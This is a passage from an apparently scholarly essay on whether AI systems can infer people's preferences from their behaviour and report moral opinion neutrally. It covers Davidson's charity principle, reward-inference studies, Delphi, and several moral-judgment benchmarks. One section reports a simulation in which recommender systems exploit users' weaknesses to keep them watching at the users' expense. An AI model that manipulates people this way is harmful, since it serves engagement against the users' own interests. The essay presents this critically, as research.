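The American philosopher Donald Davidson discussed a similar problem about language. What a person says depends on what she believes and on what her words mean. An interpreter who knows neither can make almost any translation fit, provided he attributes strange enough beliefs to her. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which holds that to interpret people, we must treat them as mostly reasonable. He thought that if we could find no sense in most of what someone said and did, we would have no grounds for saying that she had beliefs or desires.

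The principle of charity gives a good reason to reject the idea that the woman hates cake and always takes the dish she values less. If she hated it, we would expect her to avoid it at least sometimes. The principle also helps with a puzzle that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and they often agree. Since behaviour alone can't support these judgments, people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn by observation, and charity could be one of them.

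But charity doesn't tell us whether the woman likes cake or gives in to temptation, because she is mostly reasonable either way. An observer who always chose the most charitable explanation would never conclude that anyone had given in to temptation. He would also have to say that a smoker who keeps trying to stop doesn't really want to stop. He needs psychology to know how much unreasonableness to expect and in which situations.

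Davidson's principle of charity requires an interpreter to use his own idea of what is reasonable. This resembles Finnis's requirement that theorists adopt the viewpoint of reasonable people, but it is much weaker. An interpreter can see that a burglar's plan makes sense given his aims without thinking that anybody has reason to burgle houses. If Davidson is right, the designers of a machine that infers preferences need a standard of reasonableness, but that doesn't mean the standard has to be a moral one.

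### Attempts to learn biases and preferences together

Shah and colleagues tried to get around the theorem by adding as few assumptions as they could. They simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Some agents had human-like biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. They then trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, to imitate how the agents planned.

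"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) trains a neural network to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, assuming that the agent plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because the network could still infer that the agent has the opposite values and is trying to do as badly as possible by them. The paper therefore tries two versions of a further assumption. In one, the agent is close to optimal, which is much like Davidson's principle of charity. In the other, the network can first study some tasks for which it already knows the agent's reward function.

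Shah and colleagues found that learning the agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But neural networks planned so much less accurately than exact calculation that the loss of accuracy outweighed this benefit. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, machines would need some information about known human biases as well as data.

Better engineering could overcome that inaccuracy, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) left out the model of planning and trained a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples labelled with the correct rewards. It scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. The method needs no theory of how people choose, but people must behave the same way when they use the system as they did in the training data.

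The labels replace the earlier assumption about the planner. In a simulation, researchers know the correct rewards because they chose them, but with people, somebody has to say what each person wanted. A researcher can ask a volunteer to move a block and reasonably assume that the volunteer then wants to move it. It is much harder to say what someone wanted when she chose a career or decided to stay in a marriage.

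A machine's designers could instead rely on an imperfect model of how people choose. However, Skalse and Abate's mathematical analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. In their other paper, they say that removing every error from such a model will never be realistically possible.

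People may also still be learning what they like while a machine observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the machine assumes only that her choices improve until her average loss per choice approaches zero, it can learn to recommend what she likes best, but no method can guarantee that it will learn how much more she likes thrillers than comedies.

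To learn how much she values each option, the machine needs a stronger assumption. One common model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to *e* raised to the power β*R*, where *R* is the option's value and β measures how reliably the person picks what she values more. Suppose the woman in the café now takes cake on 73 days out of 100. The model then implies that

value of cake − value of salad = ln(0.73/0.27)/β ≈ 1/β.

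If β is 1, she values cake more by about 1, but if β is 2, by only about 0.5. Her choices are the same either way, so the observer's estimate of how much more she values cake depends on how reliable he assumes she is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the values of someone whose choices settle into this pattern, but their model takes β as given.

### Whether experiments on the user can help

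A machine could also change a person's circumstances to see how she reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from whether each choice succeeds or fails. The machine sees only her choices.

If the user has a fixed bias in how she perceives results, watching her isn't enough to learn what she values. Suppose a café's cake is good half the time, and she recognises every good slice but mistakes 40 per cent of the bad ones for good. She will think the cake is good 70 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). If she misjudges the salad in the same way, she will behave exactly like an unbiased customer in a café whose dishes really are good as often as she thinks. The machine can only guess which of the two she is, however long it watches.

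Unlike a fixed bias, confirmation bias makes a user ignore failures more often the more confident she already is. Biechy and colleagues prove that a machine can detect it by making a favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one who started out confident enough keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every fixed bias. For example, it can't detect the bias in users who always recognise a failure but sometimes mistake a success for one. It is still unknown whether a machine could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

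This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including one where her favourite option keeps failing. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two types of user and specify how each learns. The designers would also have to decide whether the machine may spoil someone's cake to find out how she thinks, which is a moral question.

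### From learning preferences to acting on them

If a machine learned how people's preferences and weaknesses combine, it could use this information against them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated systems that recommend one video a day, out of 1,000, to each of 150 users. Each video had five features that matched the user's preferences to some degree, and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploited the user's weaknesses. A system with full information about its users, designed to make them finish each video, succeeded about 77 per cent of the time but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that chose the video they would most enjoy succeeded only about 46 per cent of the time but left them better off.

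Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a machine to learn people's irrationalities than their values. Their simulation illustrates this danger but is weak evidence for it, because they chose the formula for how much users gain or lose. The simulation also illustrates the original theorem, because preferences and weaknesses have exactly the same effect on whether a user finishes a video, and swapping the two labels would not change anyone's behaviour. The systems could identify which features were good for users only because the researchers had supplied that information.

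The is–ought gap applies when a machine acts on what it has learned. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that learning from people's choices is not enough to make AI ethical, because people may want things that harm them or want to see others fail. People who have always been poor may ask for little because they have learned to expect little. A designer could have the machine act on what people would want if they were rational and well informed, but Gabriel says this approach is "no longer strictly empiricist", and a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

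A machine that serves more than one person must also weigh their preferences against each other. Russell told Gardels that a simple utilitarian machine could do this by maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. It would respect what Chinese people want when its action affects only them, and what Americans want when it affects only Americans. But to add utilities, the machine has to compare how strongly different people want things, and Robbins denied that observation can show how those strengths compare. If we doubled every number in one person's reward function, she would behave as before but count for twice as much in the total. Designers who give everyone the same scale may be making a fair choice, but they haven't learned it from behaviour.

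Russell accepts that conflicts between people require trade-offs, whoever makes them. He adds that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life outweighs it every time. This is a moral judgment that few people would dispute. A machine could learn from people's behaviour that most of them agree with it, but its designers would still have to decide that the machine should side with the majority against the believer.

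## Whether an AI system can report moral opinion without taking a side

A machine that acts on people's behalf has to settle conflicts between them, but one that only answers questions could report what people think. It wouldn't need to infer their values from their behaviour, because people can say whether they think an action is wrong. Finnis accepts that reports of this kind can be value-free. The makers of Delphi, an AI system from 2021, wanted it to predict people's moral judgments without prescribing anything. But when a user types "killing a bear", Delphi answers "it's wrong" without attributing that judgment to anyone.

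### How the researchers built Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the system in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They started from a language model that could already answer common-sense questions, because judging whether it is all right to tell a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing something about electricity. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations. The judgments came from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), most of whom were educated, white and American.

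The researchers produced many of the 1.7 million judgments by rewording or recombining what the crowdworkers had written, so not all of them are separate opinions. For example, they turned "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "It is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to disagree with it.

Delphi responds to small changes in a situation. It answers "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child" but "it's wrong" to "killing a bear to please a child". Jiang and colleagues report that on examples held out of the training data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3 and later OpenAI models up to GPT-4 scored between 60.2 and 79.5 per cent. Those models are now several generations old, so the comparison is only of historical interest.

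The paper isn't entirely clear about what the 92.8 per cent measures. The text describes it as a match with existing labels, but according to the chart's caption, people evaluated 1,000 test examples. In the paper's human evaluation, three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, which is a different test from matching labels. A crowdworker who finds "it's wrong" plausible may simply agree that the act is wrong, and so be judging the act rather than checking a prediction about other people.

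### Why they left the judgments to the crowd

Jiang and colleagues write that designers can give a machine moral guidance from the top down, by choosing general principles for it to apply, or from the bottom up, by collecting many people's views on simple, familiar cases. They argue that the bottom-up method leaves less room for the designers' own values, because anyone who starts from principles has to decide which ones deserve consideration. They admit that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they made some value-laden choices themselves. They say they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments.

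The method comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could study people's judgments of particular cases and look for the patterns behind them.

This method plausibly reduces the designers' influence. A designer who thinks white lies are wicked can't easily impose that view if thousands of crowdworkers find them harmless. But she still decides whose judgments to collect and how to sort them. In some of their scoring, for instance, Jiang and colleagues put "good" and "discretionary" (up to the individual) in a single positive class, because the line between them is often unclear. That class combines two different judgments, such as that people may skip a party and that skipping it is good.

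The researchers also stopped relying on the crowd's opinions when they tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and checked whether Delphi agreed with them. They assumed that every group should have every right, and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements, most often those about the poor and the homeless.

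When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failures fell to 0.2 per cent. The original wording can be read as a factual claim that a group has a right, which is sometimes false. So some of what they counted as bias may have been an accurate report that a group was unjustly denied a right.

They then trained a second version, Delphi+, on extra judgments about 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Crowdworkers again made the judgments, but the researchers chose the topics to correct the results. The failure rate fell to 0.7 per cent with the first wording and 0.1 per cent with the second.

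Few people would object to this correction, but a pollster who found that a town was prejudiced would publish the finding without adjusting it. Fixing Delphi's errors made it a better reporter if they came from poor training, but a worse reporter, and perhaps a better adviser, if they came from the crowdworkers' own prejudices. Jiang and colleagues defend the change by pointing out that Rawls later said ethics must "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can overrule common opinion. That is a good reason to correct an adviser, but it is also a moral position.

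### Whether predicting a verdict amounts to giving one

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticise the original version of Delphi. They argue that a system that issues moral judgments is normative whatever its makers say, because a moral judgment tells people how they ought to act. They accept that researchers could use the same data to describe a population's moral views, if they justified the method by comparing it with surveys and other established ways of measuring opinion. But Delphi's makers built it to give a verdict on any situation a user types in.

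Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that providing a moral judgment is normative regardless of context. Raz's lawyer can tell a tenant his legal duty without endorsing the law, and someone who knows how Delphi works could read "it's wrong" as short for "American crowdworkers would call it wrong". But the tenant knows the lawyer is talking about the law, whereas "it's wrong" doesn't show whose view it expresses. Delphi also accepts questions such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?", and most people who ask that want advice.

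Delphi's website warned users not to treat its answers as advice, but a warning can't help when another program uses the answers and nobody reads them. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for machine-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. Programs like these avoid what people would probably condemn, so whoever sets them up has endorsed the crowd's opinion for that purpose.

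Talat and colleagues also say that Delphi has no agency and can't answer for its verdicts. This doesn't defeat their main objection, because a verdict can take a side even if the system that produces it holds no opinions. A "No smoking" sign has no opinions, but it still forbids smoking, and the building's owner is responsible for it. It is harder to say who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts, because the crowdworkers never saw the new situation and the researchers say they don't necessarily endorse the judgments.

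Talat and colleagues' other criticisms, including one about sampling, would apply even if everyone read Delphi's answers as reports. Many of the situations came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was to blame. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, whereas a pollster can try to list every adult in a town. Delphi's accuracy on situations like those in the Norm Bank is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on others. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India "normal", though Jiang and colleagues say that people there consider it unclean and offensive.

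Delphi's answers also mix moral judgments with other kinds. Its answer was "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Its answer was "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant, a question of health, and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, a question of religious law. Jiang and colleagues mixed moral norms with social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who doubt that the distinction is coherent. That doubt may justify including table manners, but not advice about allergies.

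Talat and colleagues' last main criticism is about averaging moral opinions. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close to the true weight, but Talat and colleagues say that moral questions have no comparable answer that anyone can check. They point out that most people in parts of Europe may hold hostile views of the Roma, and that this does not make discrimination right. This is a strong argument against treating the average opinion as correct, and even someone who believes in moral truth can accept it, since a whole population can be wrong in the same direction. But it does not count against using averages to describe what people think.

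An average can still hide a disagreement, and Delphi's answers hide more than its training requires. Talat and colleagues presume that developers train such systems to minimise the sum of −log *p* over all the examples, where *p* is the probability the system gives to the answer a person actually gave. Suppose 100 people judge the same act, and 70 call it wrong. If the system gives "wrong" the probability *p*, the sum is

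−70 log *p* − 30 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = 0.7. A well-trained system would therefore contain an estimate of how opinion divides, and its designers discard this estimate when they display only the likeliest answer. But they couldn't safely publish the 0.7 as a poll result. The system might give the same probability to an act that everyone condemns, if it had seen too few similar cases to be sure.

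### One answer stated in three ways

Suppose researchers actually ask 100 people about "evicting a family in January for missing one month's rent". They get these answers:

| Respondents | Number | "Wrong" | "Okay" | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 60 | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| Landlords | 40 | 16 | 17 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

If the designers of an AI system have it answer "It's wrong", they have decided that the majority's opinion should stand and that the other 30 answers don't matter. The answer also endorses that opinion, and it would be the same if only 51 people had called the eviction wrong.

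The system could instead answer "70 per cent of these respondents called it wrong". This only reports an opinion, but the researchers who designed the survey made choices that affect the figure. They wrote "a family in January" where they could have written "a tenant in arrears", and they let people answer "it depends". They also chose whom to ask. In this survey, 90 per cent of tenants and 40 per cent of landlords called it wrong. If nine out of ten people in the town are tenants, and both groups answer the same way there, the figure for the whole town is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 per cent. If the researchers give tenants and landlords equal weight, it is 65 per cent. For anyone who wants to know what the town thinks, 85 per cent is the right figure. The researchers need a value judgment only if they have to decide whose opinion deserves a hearing, for instance because they think each side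 of a dispute should count equally.

The third possibility is to publish the whole table, with the exact question, the date and how the researchers found the respondents. Readers can then calculate the 85 or the 65 for themselves. The remaining choices are mostly about what to ask and how to group the answers. Someone decided that evictions were worth a survey and that readers would care more about the difference between tenants and landlords than between old and young. In Weber's terms, these are matters of value relevance. The wording of the question is still the hardest choice to defend as neutral, but readers can at least see it and ask the question again in other words.

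The full table is less useful to a landlord who wants to know what to do. He may treat the majority's opinion as advice anyway, and the designers can't stop him. They also have to decide whether to answer his moral question with opinion figures at all, which depends on what they think such a system is for.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks. One is predicting moral opinion, which they describe as estimating *P*(*j* | *q*, π), the probability that people in a population π will give the judgment *j* on a question *q*. The other is deriving a judgment from the principles of a moral theory *T*, with a valid justification. A system could do either task well and the other badly. The answer is relative to a population in the first task and a theory in the second, and a system that says only "It's wrong" leaves both out. A system that names the population or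 theory need not endorse the answer. It can say "Most of these tenants think the eviction is wrong" or "A utilitarian would object to the eviction because it does more harm than good."

### Comparing models with the spread of human opinion

Kierans and colleagues find that most tests of AI systems' moral competence address the first task. Some newer tests compare a model's answers with the whole range of human answers, not just the majority's. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts from the same Reddit forum that supplied much of Delphi's data. They used a language model to rewrite the posts so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise them. They asked each model for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as people had commented on it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with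 the human share.

On average, the best single models differed from the humans by about 25 percentage points. They came close where nearly everyone agreed, but the gap for the GPT models rose to about 34 points where opinion was almost evenly divided. Russo and colleagues observe that models often repeated the same verdict in these cases. Telling the models to answer as forum members of various ages and genders didn't solve the problem.

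Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be 5 points off when 95 per cent of people agreed, and 45 off when 55 per cent did. The GPT models did somewhat better than this in the most divided cases, so they must have varied their answers to some extent. Their makers have since replaced them, and newer models may do better or worse.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model reports opinion, because Russo and colleagues asked the models to judge each dilemma, not to estimate how people had judged it. A model that condemned an act in 55 per cent of its answers and accepted it in the rest would match a population split 55 to 45, but a user who asked once would get a single verdict, more or less at random. Another model that condemned the act every time would be taking a side, but it would report opinion better than the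 first if it correctly estimated, when asked, that 55 per cent of people condemn the act.

Matching the distribution of human opinion is also a questionable aim for an adviser. Russo and colleagues argue that people need moral advice most in disputed cases, which is probably true, since few people need advice when the answer is obvious. But it doesn't follow that the advice should reproduce the opinions of Reddit users in proportion. Whether it should is a value judgment, which a benchmark can't settle by measuring how far a model's opinions differ from people's.

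Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, wants tests of AI systems to describe models' values without prescribing what they should be. Her World Values Benchmark compares the probabilities a model gives to different answers with the answers people gave in the World Values Survey, an international poll. But she denies that a benchmark is a neutral instrument. When she asked LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, about the importance of family, its answers differed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Her benchmark therefore averages over several versions of each question.

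Wording affects surveys of people too, so pollsters publish their questions. But even a person who answers carelessly usually has some view of how much her family matters to her, and a better question might bring it out. LaMDA may have had no stable answer, however the question was worded. Researchers should therefore be more cautious about saying what a model values than what human respondents value.

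### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

A model can give different answers to a factual question about people and a moral question about the same situation. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests this with stories in which someone witnesses a crime. The stories vary in how serious the crime is and how close the witness is to the criminal, from stranger to family member. The researchers asked six models three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it?"

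In one story, the witness's best friend is breaking into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it is right to report him, but that people don't, because loyalty makes them hesitate. All six models showed the same pattern. On average, they answered in more than 90 per cent of cases that reporting was right and that they would do it themselves. They predicted that people would report the crime only about half the time, and less often when the criminal was a friend or relative.

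So these models could describe behaviour they didn't recommend, and small changes in a question switched them from description to advice. A user who doesn't notice the difference between "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" may mistake a description for advice, or the reverse.

The study provides less evidence that the predictions were accurate. To check them, the researchers gave 80 cases to four annotators, whose answers correlated well with the models' predictions. But the annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, not whether people would report it. A sister may believe she ought to turn in her brother and still keep quiet. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how closely the predictions match real behaviour.

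They also didn't ask whether most people think it right to report the crime, which is the question that matters most for reporting moral opinion. It differs from all three questions they did ask, because most people might think the sister ought to report her brother, expect her not to, and be mistaken about what she ought to do.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model that correctly predicts people's verdicts may still misreport their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 short moral problems to human annotators and language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of annotators on 88 to 89 per cent of the problems. On three of the five types of problem, the annotators and models also chose their reasons from a list.

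In one problem, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and he replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant, since a thief has to pay the toll like anyone else, while every model called it morally wrong. This was typical of the problems about excuses, where the annotators' most common classification was "irrelevant" (38 per cent) and the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57 per cent).

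The difference could matter in a new case. Suppose the driver says, "No because I borrowed this car." Someone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant will reject this one too, but someone who rejected the first because stealing is wrong doesn't have that reason to reject the second. Williams's argument about "cruel" also depended on new cases. Machidon and colleagues didn't test whether the models would go wrong in this way. They also warn that the reason a model selects may not be what produced its verdict.

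When people and models could choose several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues found little overlap between their choices, but also little between the choices of different people. They measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. For everyday wrongdoing, the average was 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. For excuses, the figures were 0.235 and 0.265. People who agree on a verdict evidently disagree a good deal about why, though the study had only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background. A careful report would therefore have to give the range of people's reasons as well as the range of their verdicts. It is much harder to show that most people think an act is wrong because it breaks a promise than to show that most people think it is wrong.

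Russo and colleagues also found that models mentioned a narrower range of values than people did. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common values. A model that summarised the debate in its usual terms would probably leave out many of the reasons people give.

### Asking people which values are wiser

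Designers could also ask the public to evaluate openly, instead of trying to avoid evaluation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a way to do this, called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about what matters in a particular situation, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and records each person's answer on a "values card". Participants then see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Their judgments form a graph, a network in which links lead from one value to another that participants considered wiser.

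The method relies on Charles Taylor's account of values as the standards people use to make choices, excluding merely practical ones. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but she may value one quiet enough for an intimate talk. In the abortion case, one participant's card was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another was about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

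Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions. They report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

This avoids one problem with Delphi, because a value doesn't win just by being the most common. People can hold one value and recognise another as wiser. Readers can also inspect the graph, find a comparison they disagree with and argue about it, which Talat and colleagues consider essential to ethics. But the links still depend on participants' votes, and a majority can be wrong about which value is wiser, just as it can be wrong about the Roma. As with Alexandrova's public consultations, the 89 per cent figure shows that people accepted the process, not that the result is correct.

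The designers' values also affect what the graph can contain. Klingefjord and colleagues exclude slogans and ideological commitments such as "pro-life", because they want values specific enough to guide a model's answers. The two cards about the girl are easy to reconcile, since an adviser could respect her choice and also suggest she talk to someone older. But a participant who opposes abortion may believe that it is killing, and a card about finding wise advisers doesn't express that belief. The participants may find it easier to agree partly because the method leaves out what they disagree about.

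Klingefjord and colleagues are open about most of their value judgments. They say what they count as a value, and one of their stated aims is for the graph to contain wiser values as more people take part. They count it as a success that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top. This is a judgment about whose opinion should carry weight, and critics can dispute it because the researchers have stated it.

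The graph is only a report that these 500 Americans considered some values wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues leave training a model on it to future work. A company that trained a model on the graph would be endorsing the participants' choices and would have to defend them to users who disagreed.
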